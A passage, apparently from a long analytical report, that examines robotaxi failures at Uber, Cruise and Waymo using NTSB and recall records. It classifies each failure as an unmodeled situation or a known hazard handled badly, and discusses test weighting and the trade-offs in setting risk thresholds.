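| By exposure (1 percent of conflicts) | 1% | 99.5% | Release |
| By exposure and severity | 4.8% | 97.6% | Hold |
| By exposure and severity, if the class is 1 in 100,000 conflicts | 0.005% | 99.998% | Release |

The software and the test results are the same in every row. The last row shows that weighting can also hide failures in a class. If a fleet has 100,000 conflicts a year, the software would fail in this class about once every two years. The developer might reasonably accept that rate if the failures only dented bumpers, but not if they killed children.

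If the twenty tests are a random draw from the class, the true failure rate plausibly lies between 27 and 73 percent, which puts the weighted pass rate between 96.5 and 98.7 percent. The developer should hold the release at either end of that range, so the small sample matters less than the estimate of exposure. The decision changes to release if the class makes up less than about 0.4 percent of conflicts, and a developer may struggle to tell 0.3 percent from 0.5 percent for an uncommon event.

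Waymo reduces this problem by also scoring each of its 35 groups of scenarios separately. If the groups were equal in size, each would contain about 370 scenarios. A class of 20 scenarios would make up only about 5 percent of its group, so good results on the other 350 could still hide failures in that class.

### Accepted weaknesses and later updates

A developer may also find a weakness, rate it correctly and release the vehicle anyway. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows how a weakness can be recorded, using the emergency brake of a small robot with four lidars. Heavy snow can shorten the lidars' range so much that the robot brakes too late. The team rated this 2 for severity on a scale from 0 to 3 and 1 for exposure on a scale from 1 to 4, and noted that adding radar could help. They also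 follow the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows a developer to stop when further improvement is not worth the effort.

Companies can record perception weaknesses in the same way. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023), a paper from Bosch, uses about 20,000 data points from drives near Stuttgart to map the areas around a car where its lidar system missed objects. The system missed more objects at a distance than close by. A company with such a map knows about the weakness before any crash, whether or not it has written a scenario for it.

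These ratings depend on where the vehicle drives. An exposure rating of 1 for heavy snow is sensible in Phoenix, but it becomes wrong when the company expands to a city where heavy snow is common, and somebody has to remember to change it.

A software update can cause a regression, meaning it breaks behavior that worked before. Suppose passengers complain that the robotaxi brakes whenever a neighboring car drifts within its lane. The engineers make the prediction module less sensitive, and the vehicle now takes a full second to react to a real cut-in instead of half a second. In the 8-meter example, that extra half second was the difference between firm braking and a probable crash. The earlier test result was correct, but it applies only to the old software.

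### Underweighted and mis-scored

A scenario is *underweighted* if it is in the catalog but the developer gave it too few tests or too little influence on the release decision. It is *mis-scored* if the developer tested it, or the vehicle perceived it, but it was then rated as less dangerous or more acceptable than it was. The failure points between catalog and road are grouped under these terms below.

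| What went wrong | Term |
|---|---|
| The parameter range was too narrow | Underweighted if the same response is right beyond the range, otherwise unmodeled |
| The developer ran too few concrete tests | Underweighted |
| Simulated sensors or road users differed from real ones and hid a failure | Mis-scored |
| The pass criterion missed the harm | Mis-scored |
| The class had too small a weight in the overall result | Underweighted |
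| The developer accepted a known weakness | Mis-scored if it rated the risk too low, otherwise accepted residual risk |
| A later update broke the behavior | Underweighted if the developer did not rerun the scenario, mis-scored if it did and the test wrongly passed |

The first row uses the response test from the previous section. If hard braking is also the right response to a gap of 3 meters, this is a harder version of the same situation. If the vehicle can avoid a crash only by slowing down before the other car moves over, the situation requires a different response, and a catalog that starts at 5 meters does not contain it. Apart from this second case, every row describes a known situation handled badly.

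Mis-scoring can happen in testing, when behavior that would be dangerous on the road is recorded as a pass, or during driving, when the vehicle's own software misjudges the danger. For instance, the software might give an object too low a "damage score", a term from one Waymo recall. Recall reports mostly reveal misjudgments by the vehicle, because companies are asked to describe the defect in their product, not the history of their tests.

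A vehicle can misjudge a situation on the road even if the simulated test for it was sound. The simulator runs the same driving software, so software that underestimates the danger of a cut-in on the road may well do the same in simulation, hit the simulated car and correctly fail the test. If the vehicle later makes the same mistake in traffic, the developer may never have run that test, the simulation may not have triggered the mistake, the pass criterion may not have caught it, or the developer may have seen the failure and released the software anyway. These explanations call for different remedies, and readers can't tell which one applies from a recall report that describes the failure only as the software underestimating the danger.

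### Diagnosing a failure

Five questions help to classify a failure once investigators have ruled out broken equipment.

| Question | Supports "unmodeled" | Supports "known, handled badly" |
|---|---|---|
| Was the type on record before the event? | No scenario, memo, earlier incident or design rule covers it | At least one of them does |
| Did the vehicle detect it? | Only as an unspecified object (weak support) | Yes, and it assigned a specific category, such as "school bus" |
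| Did it choose a wrong response? | It applied a general rule because it had no specific one | It had the right rule but broke it or gave another goal priority |
| Did an earlier version behave correctly? | No version did (weak support) | Yes, until an update |
| What did the fix change? | It added a category or rule | It changed a priority, threshold or weight |

The question about the record matters most, because the definitions depend on what the developer had represented or identified. The other questions provide indirect evidence when the record is secret. If an earlier version of the software handled the scenario correctly, that is fairly strong evidence that the developer knew of it, though the software may have succeeded by accident, for example because it stopped for everything. The type of fix is weaker evidence, because engineers may add a category to solve a problem they have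 known about for years, or change a threshold as a quick patch for something that surprised them.

A vehicle can detect an object that its developer never tested for, because lidar measures the distance to most solid surfaces, whatever the object. In the small-car experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the modular system found obstacles by grouping nearby depth points into clusters, so it could detect a sofa in the road even if no one had thought of sofas. Even a specific category, such as "tow truck", shows only that the designers provided for the object, not for everything it might be doing. A missed object also doesn't prove that the scenario was missing from the catalog, since the developer may have tested it with sensor data that were too clean.

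Suppose a car pulling a low, empty trailer cuts in front of a robotaxi, and the robotaxi follows the car at a distance that leaves no room for the trailer. The company reports that the software detected a low object without identifying it and treated it as harmless debris, and that an update adds a category for trailers. No earlier version of the software handled the situation better. On this evidence, the situation was probably unmodeled. Then a former employee produces a two-year-old list of test scenarios that includes "car with empty trailer cuts in". The answers to the other four questions stay the same, but the failure now counts as a known situation handled badly.

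## Failures in situations the designers had not modeled

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the best-documented candidate for an unmodeled situation, because federal investigators examined both the software's design and the crash data. The other strong candidates are two crashes by Cruise (General Motors' former robotaxi company), Waymo's collisions with the towed pickup, and the December 2025 power outage that left Waymo vehicles stopped at San Francisco intersections. Some of these failures involved several decisions, which fall into different categories under the diagnostic questions.

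### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV under the control of Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, where there was no crosswalk. The system was still in development, so Uber had put a human operator behind the wheel. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash.

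According to the NTSB, the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 44 mph and was still about 110 meters away. Even gentle braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped it within about 65 meters. The system tracked her until the crash but kept reclassifying her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
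| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed an object's type, it discarded the object's past positions. It repeatedly changed the type of a woman who was walking steadily toward the car's lane, and each time it had to predict her path from the new type alone. It predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle would travel along its lane and that an unknown object would stay still.

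Uber's software gave pedestrians a likely destination only if they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB concluded that it never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing elsewhere, and that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". That is close to an unmodeled situation. However, the NTSB also explains that the software could use a person's observed speed and direction to predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, as long as it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had therefore made some provision for such people, but it did not apply to the woman because the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

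Tests with pedestrians in crosswalks would not have filled the gap, because crossing elsewhere is a separate scenario that calls for a different response. A driver stops for someone waiting at a crosswalk, but elsewhere normally continues past a person who is waiting and brakes for one who keeps walking. The failure to predict the woman's path is best classified as unmodeled, though the partial provision leaves some doubt.

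The car's failure to brake hard at the end, however, was a known situation handled badly, because Uber had identified emergencies as a type of situation and chosen to rely on the operator. Uber defined an emergency as a need to brake harder than 7 m/s² or to increase the braking faster than a set limit. The system recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. In any emergency, it held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The same rules would have applied if a car ahead had stopped suddenly.

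Uber also had good reasons to expect people to cross there. Its test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times. The wide median had brick paths that looked like a walkway, and four signs told pedestrians not to cross. Uber's maps recorded the signs along its routes, presumably including these. Volvo had built a pedestrian detection and braking system into the car, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. With its system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

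After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its type changed, and removed the one-second delay. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* includes Uber's account of how a September 2018 version handled the recorded sensor data. That version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result is Uber's own, on a crash its engineers had studied for months, but it suggests that the sensors had supplied enough information to brake earlier.

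### A bus with a hidden front section

On March 23, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus, which had two sections connected by a joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the failure required three conditions: the robotaxi initially detected both sections, the rear section then blocked its view of the front one, and the bus slowed down close to the robotaxi within a few seconds.

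All three occurred as the bus pulled out of a stop. Once the bus was in the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi's sensors could detect only its rear section. The software still assumed that the front section was moving forward in traffic and the rear would follow. When the bus slowed, the software relied on this assumption instead of what the sensors were measuring a short distance ahead, and the robotaxi braked too late.

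The first two of the circumstances that Cruise called rare are ordinary. When any articulated bus pulls out of a stop, the cars behind it can see its full length until it straightens out and its rear section blocks their view of the front. City buses also brake often. But Cruise reported only one such collision in ten weeks with 300 vehicles running the affected software, so the timing probably had to be quite exact.

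The evidence points to a known situation handled badly, and probably to a regression. This failure looks unmodeled only if the description of the situation includes the hidden front section, which doesn't change the correct response of braking when the bus ahead slows down. The software had a specific way of predicting how the two sections of such a vehicle move together, so the engineers had clearly thought about articulated buses but missed a weakness in their prediction method. Cruise traced the fault to a software release on January 12, 2023, which suggests that earlier versions would have braked in time.

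### The towed pickup

Waymo's collisions with the towed pickup in Phoenix on December 11, 2023, are better evidence of an unmodeled situation. Waymo reported that the tow truck was driving straight ahead in a center turn lane and that the pickup stuck out into the travel lane on the right. Because the wheels on its rearmost axle were turned to one side, the pickup never lined up behind the tow truck. A Waymo vehicle in the travel lane approached from behind and hit the pickup.

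Waymo does not say what incorrect path its software predicted for the pickup. The software may have predicted that the pickup would move back into line behind the tow truck, as a trailer does after a turn, and clear the lane. A driver who watched the pickup for a few seconds would have seen that it was not moving back into line.

Most of the available answers to the diagnostic questions favor "unmodeled". The software seems to have applied a general assumption about vehicles to one that did not fit it. The recall covers all fifth-generation software before the December 20, 2023 release, so Waymo does not identify any earlier version that handled the situation correctly. By the response test, an ordinary towing scenario would not have covered this one either. This conclusion would change if Waymo's catalog turned out to contain a towed vehicle in that position.

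Waymo described the configuration as "exceptionally rare" but gave no figure. A second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup several minutes after the first. The collisions were not independent, because the tow truck had kept going after the first one and both Waymo vehicles had the same weakness. If encounters were independent and the fleet met such a pickup once a year, the chance of another encounter within ten minutes would be about 1 in 50,000. A rare situation that stays on the road can cause several collisions, so its rarity per mile is a poor predictor of how many.

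Counting the second collision as a known situation would be harsh, since the first vehicle had recorded it only a few minutes earlier. A company could still prepare for such a case without anticipating towed pickups, for example by keeping its other vehicles away from an unexplained collision until someone has looked at the recording. Neither collision injured anyone, as the vehicles were moving in the same direction at similar speeds.

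### Three decisions in the Cruise pedestrian crash

On the night of October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco. When the light turned green, both accelerated toward a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A woman walked into the crosswalk against the signal, passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, and she ended up in front of the robotaxi. She survived with severe injuries.

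In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) assembled a timeline from a law firm's report and a technical analysis that Cruise had commissioned. He recommends assuming that both documents present Cruise as favorably as possible. Cruise published only a redacted version of the technical analysis. The times below are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit the woman.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
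| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the robotaxi's lane while it accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.41 | The robotaxi's software predicts an imminent collision |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to steer and brake |
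| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over and drags her along |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The robotaxi made at least three mistakes. It did not predict that the woman might end up in its lane, it braked late, and it pulled over while she was under it.

The software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan but did not account for a possible collision between them. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, infers that it apparently had no way to represent such a collision or its consequences. On that evidence, the designers had not modeled the situation. When Cruise employees discussed whether the software could have tracked her through the impact, they called the case "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", which suggests that it was not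 in their test catalog. Koopman cautions, however, that outsiders do not know whether Cruise had identified the risk and accepted it, which would make the situation a known one.

Koopman considers it "quite foreseeable" that a car will throw a pedestrian into another lane, though he accepts that predicting where the person will land may be impractical. But the software didn't need that prediction to slow the car when a collision was about to happen in the next lane. The car should arguably have been going more slowly already. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and reduce their speed, but this robotaxi more than doubled its speed because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. A pedestrian in a crosswalk is a very well-known situation, and it led up to the event that the designers had not modeled.

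The car braked late in a situation its software was built to handle. The software treated any unidentified "occupied space" in the car's way as a possible pedestrian and braked for it, so it did not need to understand how the woman had entered the lane. If the car had started to brake as soon as she entered, 0.78 seconds before impact, it would have avoided her, even allowing for the brakes' response time. The software waited about half a second to send the command, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

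Whether the half-second delay was bad depends on the comparison. The technical analysis for Cruise found that a human driver could not have reacted in time at that point, so the robotaxi might have passed a test that only required it to match a human from that moment on. Koopman responds that the industry promotes its vehicles partly on their fast reactions. The technical analysis also acknowledged that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved in this type of situation. The software had the right rule but applied it late, so this failure fits "known, handled badly" better, though it is less damning than what came next.

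Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that its vehicles were designed to either pull over or stay put after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The system wrongly classified this frontal collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, before Cruise's remote staff could intervene. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, and a front wheel spun because her body was holding the car back. The spinning wheel eventually triggered a fault response that stopped the car, which might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

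The Cruise vehicle handled a known situation badly when it pulled over after hitting a pedestrian. A driver who hits someone should stay put wherever that person has ended up, and Cruise's design already included staying put. The vehicle wrongly rated a collision that had trapped someone as one after which it could safely move. Koopman thinks the training data probably contained no pedestrian trapped under the car, which would make this an edge case by his definition but would not make the situation unmodeled.

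Cruise estimated that a collision of this type, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If all 950 vehicles in the recall had driven 100 miles a day, that rate would have meant one such collision every three and a half months to three years. Cruise's chief executive had called the crash an "extremely rare event" when he justified keeping the fleet on the road. But Koopman points out that road deaths are also usually counted per 100 million miles or so. A company running a large fleet has to plan for events that happen once in that distance, even though they are rare for any one car.

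Cruise spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and running extensive simulations of comparable circumstances to reach its estimate. The company could evidently simulate such collisions once it had a reason to. Its software update made the vehicle stay put in the same situation, but the recall report mentions no change to how the software anticipates nearby collisions or how quickly it brakes.

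NHTSA had opened a wider investigation into whether Cruise's vehicles took enough care around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five of these ended in a collision, and in all five the vehicle took evasive action. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations, so there is no public finding on whether the failure to anticipate and the late braking were also defects.

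### Dark traffic lights across San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its vehicles got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and some vehicles waited in the street.

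Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state, that its vehicles had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours after noon. Around 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo notes that this count includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that over 96 percent of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself.

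The remaining stops still caused serious problems. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles manually. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the head of the city's emergency department testified at a city hearing in March 2026 that one of her staff had spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

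The same outlet put the number of Waymo's remote assistants at about 70. Suppose that all 70 were on duty, that each request took one minute to answer, and that each vehicle drove for five minutes between requests. With 400 vehicles, about 67 requests would come in per minute, and the assistants could just keep up. With 800 vehicles, they would need 800 / 70 = 11.4 minutes to answer one request from each, so each vehicle would drive for five minutes and then stand still for more than six. Apart from the number of assistants, these figures are invented, but they show how a safety check that works for a small fleet can immobilize much of a fleet twice the size, even though each vehicle behaves as before.

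Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that poor management of the queue of requests could have made the delays even longer. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Answering a blocked vehicle's request doesn't help until the vehicle in front moves, so staff may have to handle requests in a particular order.

The dark traffic light was a known situation, and Waymo's vehicles usually handled it correctly. The surge of simultaneous requests to remote staff was probably unmodeled. Waymo called the combination of circumstances a "novel challenge", and a scenario catalog built for collision avoidance would not obviously include a shortage of remote staff. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. However, Waymo may have considered such a surge in its emergency planning,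 which is not public, and in that case the situation was known.

Waymo's later changes fit this reading. It added an alert for sudden increases in requests for help at dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), vehicles that receive this information no longer need to ask for help at each dark light. The changes gave the vehicles a way to represent a citywide outage but taught them almost nothing new about crossing an intersection.

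### Evidence from before the failure

Almost any situation seems foreseeable after a crash, so it is fairer to count only what people could have known beforehand. In Tempe, the signs on the median and Volvo's pedestrian detection existed before the crash. Before the San Francisco outage, Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had called for emergency planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants, and in late 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for emergencies. Waymo had also been through smaller outages, so it only had to consider how a larger one would affect a larger fleet.

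There is less evidence that the designers could have foreseen the Nissan throwing a woman into Cruise's lane. Koopman called this foreseeable after the crash, and hindsight may have influenced him. But a collision in the next lane can obviously spill into one's own, and human drivers slow down for that reason without predicting where anyone will land. The towed pickup is the only case with no sign that anyone had raised the problem or would have been likely to. Even there, tow trucks are common, and the strange part was the pickup's position.

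Most of the unmodeled situations in these cases were foreseeable. A developer could argue that no one can list every foreseeable situation, so missing one is not necessarily careless. That defense is reasonable for a pickup towed at an angle, but weak for people crossing the street away from a crosswalk or for a power failure in an earthquake-prone city.

Some of these gaps are also easier to find outside a simulator. Koopman, interviewed by the journalist Junko Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, proposed a full-scale emergency drill with robotaxis in San Francisco. US airports must hold such a drill every three years, with volunteers playing the injured, and it can reveal problems such as a wrong phone number for a hospital. Koopman described stopping at one dead traffic light as the minimum to expect of a robotaxi, but a drill would also show what happens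 when a thousand robotaxis reach dead lights at once.

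## Known hazards that the vehicle rated too low

Utility poles, gates and flooded streets are far more common than pickups towed at an angle. Waymo has filed a recall over each, and each time there are signs that its engineers had already planned for the hazard or knew about the weakness.

### A utility pole in an alley

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo vehicle in Phoenix was pulling over at low speed in an alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The crash damaged the car but injured no one. Waymo reported that such a collision could happen when four conditions held together:

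1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no "hard road edge" between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the vehicle's intended path, for example because the vehicle was pulling over next to it.
4. Nothing else stood near the pole that the vehicle would have steered around.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would cause. Driving software needs some estimate like this because roads often have plastic bags, leaves and paper cups on them. Braking hard for each one would make the ride unpleasant, and the car behind might hit the robotaxi. If the perception system gives a bag a low score, the planner can treat driving through it as nearly harmless and rank it above braking or swerving.

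The same mechanism can cause the car to hit a pole. The planner uses the score to choose a path, so if a pole gets the same low score as a plastic bag, a path through the pole gets almost no penalty. The vehicle can detect the pole, locate it to within a few centimeters and still drive into it.

Engineers have to choose how high an object's hazard rating must be before the vehicle avoids it. A lower threshold causes more needless maneuvers but fewer collisions. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a fleet finds 10,000 harmless objects and 100 solid ones in its path in one month. A needless maneuver counts as 1 unit of harm, and hitting a solid object counts as 100 units at parking speed or 2,000 units at 40 mph.

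| Threshold | Needless maneuvers | Solid objects hit | Total cost at parking speed | Total cost at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,000 | 1 | 3,100 | 5,000 |
| Medium | 500 | 4 | 900 | 8,500 |
| High | 50 | 20 | 2,050 | 40,050 |

At parking speed the medium threshold is best, even though the fleet then hits four solid objects a month. At 40 mph the low threshold is best, so one setting can't suit both speeds. Uber delayed emergency braking by one second because of the same worry about false alarms. Engineers can only reduce both false alarms and missed hazards by improving the score or adding a second safeguard that doesn't depend on it.

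Waymo had a second safeguard in its map, the hard road edge, which presumably works like a curb that the planner will not cross. If so, it protects the vehicle from a pole whatever the pole's score. Waymo's remedy included a software update and map changes meant to ensure that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles by including such an edge. That wording suggests that Waymo already had a rule for poles like this one and that the map of the alley did not follow it.

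A second safeguard can also hide a fault in the first. Suppose Waymo had simulated a hundred pullovers next to poles, all on correctly drawn maps. The vehicle would have stayed behind the map's hard edge and passed every time, even if perception had scored every pole too low. To find the fault, the engineers would have had to remove the edge from the test map.

Waymo could fairly reply that the four conditions rarely coincide. The affected software went back to March 2022, and the recall report mentions only one such collision. However, the conditions are not independent, because poles in alleys often stand at the edge of the pavement with no curb and little else around them. Suppose that in alleys the first and last conditions each hold half the time, the pole is in the path one time in 20, and perception gives it too low a score one time in 100. All four would then coincide once in 8,000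 encounters with a pole in an alley, compared with once in 100 million if they were independent and each held one time in 100.

A better argument for calling the situation unmodeled is that a driver has to steer around a pole on the drivable surface but doesn't have to respond to one behind a curb. By the response test, a catalog with poles only behind curbs would not cover the alley. This argument fails if Waymo's map specification already required an edge around poles on the drivable surface, because a design provision is enough to make a situation known. Waymo doesn't date the specification, but it reports that it started producing map updates on the day of the crash, which suggests that the requirement already existed.

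Rarity is not much of an excuse for Waymo either, because two of the four conditions were shortcomings of its own system. The map was missing an edge, and the perception system scored the pole too low. The third condition is true of nearly every collision with a fixed object. The pole collision is therefore best classified as a known situation handled badly.

### Chains and gates

In its recall over chains and gates, Waymo states that it had already identified collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers as an area for improvement through its internal safety processes, and was working on software updates, when NHTSA opened its evaluation on May 13, 2024. The statement makes the company look diligent, but it also means Waymo cannot claim that the later collisions came as a surprise.

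The seven collisions NHTSA asked about happened between December 2022 and April 2024. The nine Waymo reported later happened between February and December 2024, so at least one was missing from NHTSA's list despite happening in the period it covered. The last was on December 11, five weeks after Waymo released the improved software and two weeks before the whole fleet had it. Waymo does not say which version that vehicle was running. It claims only that the new software "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions.

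Waymo attributes the collisions either to how its system detected the barrier or to how the system responded after detecting it. It does not say which explanation applies to each of the 16 cases.

A lidar can miss a thin chain until the car is close to it. Suppose the lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart vertically. At 30 meters the gap between beams is about 5 centimeters, so a chain 2 centimeters thick can hang between two beams and return no signal. At 10 meters the gap is under 2 centimeters, and at least one beam should hit the chain. A car entering a driveway at 5 m/s (11 mph) can still stop in time, because it needs only about 4 meters with gentle braking. At 13 m/s the same braking takes 28 meters, which is too far if the lidar first detects the chain at 10 meters.

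In a response failure, the software detects the barrier but does the wrong thing. It may give a thin chain too low a damage score, or expect a gate to open before the vehicle reaches it. Better sensors would do little to correct these errors, and if the vehicle had not detected the chain, more careful planning would not help much. Without a breakdown of the 16 cases, outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo mostly had detection failures or response failures, or whether its tests could have revealed them. A simulator with very clean sensor data would probably make a chain too easy to detect, but it could still expose a planner that drives through gates.

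The earliest collisions might still have been unmodeled. Waymo says only that it identified the problem before the evaluation began, not when. If its catalog had no chains or gates in December 2022, its engineers may have learned of the gap from the first collision. "Gate-like barriers" is also a broad category. A driver waits for an automatic gate to open but has to turn around at a locked chain, so a catalog could cover one and not the other.

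That argument cannot cover all 16 collisions. A driver must stop first for either a locked chain or a closed gate, and Waymo had identified both by the spring of 2024, so any later collision was a known situation handled badly. Whether the earlier ones were too depends on the unpublished date.

Waymo kept its fleet on the road while it worked on the software, which may have been a reasonable decision to accept a known risk. None of the 16 collisions injured anyone, but 16 is too few to show that injuries were rare. Even if 17 percent of such collisions caused an injury, 16 in a row without one would happen about 5 percent of the time. Waymo was accepting residual risk if it had estimated the danger well from speeds and impact forces, but it may have rated the risk too low if it had relied on the absence of injuries so far.

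### Floodwater in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo said the vehicle "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept it into a creek. This was the city's second Waymo flood incident that month, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026). Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles across two generations of its driving system.

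Waymo described the defect as a failure to stop on "higher speed roadways" but didn't explain why speed matters. The engineers may have been reluctant to let a vehicle stop in a fast lane, where the driver behind may not expect it. That would be the damage-score trade-off again, this time between the danger of a needless stop and the danger of the water. Or the vehicle may have recognized the water too late, though it would have needed only about 55 meters to stop from 40 mph with gentle braking.

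Waymo had warning of the flood hazard before the San Antonio incident. Government Technology reported that Waymo vehicles carrying passengers had already got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix, including during a storm the previous September. After the San Antonio incident, Waymo told the same outlet that it was reviewing its operations there "to refine our flood monitoring mitigations", which implies that it already had some in place.

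Someone defending Waymo would first point out that cameras and lidar do not directly measure the depth of muddy water, and that a few centimeters can determine whether a car gets through safely. A 2.2-tonne car with a footprint of 9 square meters floats once the water is about 25 centimeters above its underside, if little water gets in. Its tires lose grip before that, and a current can then push it off the road. Waymo (2022) also noted that wet roads create reflections in camera images and that rain can alter sensor data. A simulator would have to reproduce all of this, as well as the force of the current.

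Depth also matters for the response test because drivers go slowly through a shallow puddle but stop for a deep flood. If Waymo's catalog had contained only "water on the road", with slowing down as the right response, a deep flood would have been an unmodeled situation, and the vehicle would have done what its designers intended.

But the software had already made the distinction this defense depends on, because it classified the water as potentially untraversable rather than as a puddle. A driver who thinks a road may be impassable should stay out of the water even without knowing its depth. Better depth measurement would have helped the vehicle decide when it could safely continue, but the vehicle could have stopped without it. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a known situation handled badly, because the vehicle correctly identified the type of hazard and still chose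 the wrong response.

### An unfinished remedy

Waymo first restricted where and when its vehicles drove. The recall report lists no change to what a vehicle does once it detects floodwater. A month later, on May 20, another empty Waymo vehicle got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta, according to The Washington Times (2026). That street may not have had a high speed limit, so the defect may not have been identical, but Waymo already knew by then that flooded streets were a problem.

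On May 11, NHTSA noted in its letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo had not supplied the final remedy it had promised, and told the company to file an amended report. News coverage up to November 23 mentions no such filing. By contrast, Waymo described a finished software remedy in its recall report for freeway construction zones.

Before returning to San Antonio in September, Waymo updated its software to change its alerts for heavy rain and improve the vehicles' ability to detect floodwater and adjust their routes, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). However, by Waymo's own account, the vehicle in April had detected the water, so better detection alone would not have saved it. The change to navigation may be the one that matters, but Waymo has not said publicly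 whether its vehicles now stop for such water on fast roads.

Stopping too readily also causes problems. In early May 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin blocked a lane because of water on the road while human drivers got through in the next lane, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. During a heavy storm in San Francisco on November 18, another stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the only passable lanes, according to Barmann's *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026). The city's mayor counted at least five Waymo vehicles immobilized in flooded streets that day, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The count does not separate vehicles that stopped out of caution from any that the water disabled.

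A simple rule shows how cautious a vehicle should be. If p is the probability that the water is too deep, the vehicle should stop when

p × cost of driving into deep water > (1 − p) × cost of a needless stop

If driving into deep water is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, the vehicle should stop whenever the probability that the water is deep is above 0.1 percent. It would then stop for almost any water whose depth it cannot judge. If stopping would block a fire engine's only open lane, a needless stop might be 50 times as harmful, and the threshold rises to about 5 percent. The right response therefore depends on the traffic as well as the water. A test that only checks whether the vehicle stays dry would not penalize needless stops.

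## Known rules and road closures that were overridden or missed

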